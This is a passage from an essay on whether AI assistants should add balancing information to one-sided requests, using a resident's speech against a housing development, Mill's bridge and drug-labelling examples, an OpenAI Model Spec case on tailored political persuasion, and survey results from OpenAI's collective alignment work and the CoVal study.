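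Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if we ask whether the user chose a one-sided answer. The resident who types "write the case against it" has chosen one, but she may not have if she types "what are the harms of it?" Few of the searchers Leung and Urminsky studied said they were trying to confirm a belief.

Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man without infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger were only possible and the man could think clearly, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

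A resident who asks about harms because she is trying to make up her mind doesn't want a one-sided answer. Including the benefits helps her decide, even though she didn't ask for them. When she asks for a brief arguing one side, she already knows in general terms what it will leave out, so the assistant has much less to warn her about.

Mill thought that labelling a dangerous drug did not violate liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what it is. But he objected that requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make the drug expensive and sometimes impossible to get. By analogy, a line saying that the brief covers one side is easy to defend, but making the resident justify herself before she gets the brief is harder. Asking her one optional question about her purpose would be a small burden, though.

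OpenAI allows only explicit instructions to override balance, so that any shift in the assistant's stance stays visible to the user.

However, the wording of a question doesn't always show whether the person has chosen to hear only one side. A nurse who asks for a drug's side effects probably already knows its benefits. But an unneeded paragraph about them wastes only a few seconds of the nurse's time, whereas someone who needed that paragraph and didn't get it may never learn that anything was missing. That favours covering both sides by default when a question asks about only one, as long as the addition is short and the user can turn it off by asking for "only the harms".

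Asking for a one-sided brief doesn't mean agreeing to every omission either. Suppose the resident's speech attacks a six-storey building, but the developer has already cut it to three storeys. The speech could embarrass her in front of the committee, so an assistant that knows about the change should tell her. Doing so is part of writing a good brief.

People's purposes can also change after they ask. Nguyen observes that many people build a Facebook network to keep up with friends and then use it to follow the news, even though it works badly for that. The resident might order a brief for her speech and, a month later, treat its eight objections as her considered view of the flats. Nguyen warns that when people choose sources that agree with them, time and the design of the technology make it easy to forget that the agreement was guaranteed. No rule about how assistants interpret requests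 can prevent this, because the resident was honest about what she wanted when she asked.

Standing instructions are harder to judge. If the resident once tells an assistant with a memory never to mention arguments for building, she has explicitly chosen a slant for every later answer, including answers to questions she hasn't thought of yet. She can delete the instruction in seconds, but she has to remember it is there. An occasional reminder would respect her choice better than either ignoring the instruction or silently following it for years.

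Explicit consent also isn't always enough, because an assistant can't check who is asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he is a 41-year-old father of two daughters who plans to vote for a particular candidate. He wants to test his beliefs, so he asks the assistant to change his mind. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant declines to tailor political persuasion to him but offers information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the opponent. OpenAI reasons that if the assistant complied fully, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

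It is a little perverse that this man, who is trying to correct his own selective exposure, gets less wholehearted help than someone who asks for a speech praising their favourite candidate, which OpenAI allows. He may not lose much, since the research Petrova describes found that personalised messages worked no better than a basic argument. But that finding also weakens the reason for the restriction.

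For most requests, the assistant should go by what the user intends. If she clearly asks for one side, it should argue that side properly and put anything else she needs to know outside the text. If she only asks a question that leans toward one side, it should answer a slightly broader question. The main exceptions are requests that could harm other people, because the user's consent isn't enough to justify those.

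### What people told OpenAI they wanted

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by OpenAI's written rules, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

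Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure supports the rules less than it appears to, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data and may partly have predicted what people like instead of applying the rules. OpenAI also cites its rule about arguing from any point on the opinion spectrum as an example of a statement that people could interpret in many ways and so rank differently.

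According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), many participants wanted the assistant to write more political content tailored to particular people or groups than OpenAI allows. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It clarified that assistants may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or campaign, so the resident's neighbour could ask for a speech backing a councillor who supports the flats.

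OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider effects such as mass targeted persuasion. One letter tailored to a voter can look harmless even if a million such letters would not, so a survey of this kind will tend to understate support for limits. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that OpenAI kept the final decision. People who worry about companies limiting access to arguments would probably object to that, even if they agreed with this particular restriction.

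The most recent evidence on how people want assistants to handle one-sided questions comes from the same survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analysed what participants thought a good answer should do or avoid. Participants rated suggested criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One prompt asked about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal", which is one-sided in much the same way as the resident's question about harms.

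On average, participants positively rated criteria for the answer that conflicted with each other. One was to give only the requested advantages of polygyny, without moral or religious commentary, and another was to point out its drawbacks for women. The researchers also made a shorter list of highly rated criteria that didn't conflict, which called for factual, cited advantages and some mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. An assistant that answered the question and then broadened it slightly would produce something close to this.

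Another prompt was the question of whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. On average, participants gave a positive rating to presenting arguments for and against. The shorter list for this prompt also included giving thorough pros and cons so that users could reach their own conclusions.

These ratings call for caution because only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so an apparent disagreement could involve very few people, and because a language model helped draw up the shorter lists. In a follow-up with 982 people, Hitzig and colleagues found that when two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. What people say they want is therefore only a modest guide to which answer they will choose.

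Neither of these prompts asked for a persuasive case, and participants were judging answers to a hypothetical user. They might want a stranger's question about polygyny to get a broad answer, but still be annoyed if they asked for a speech against the flats and it included the case for building them.
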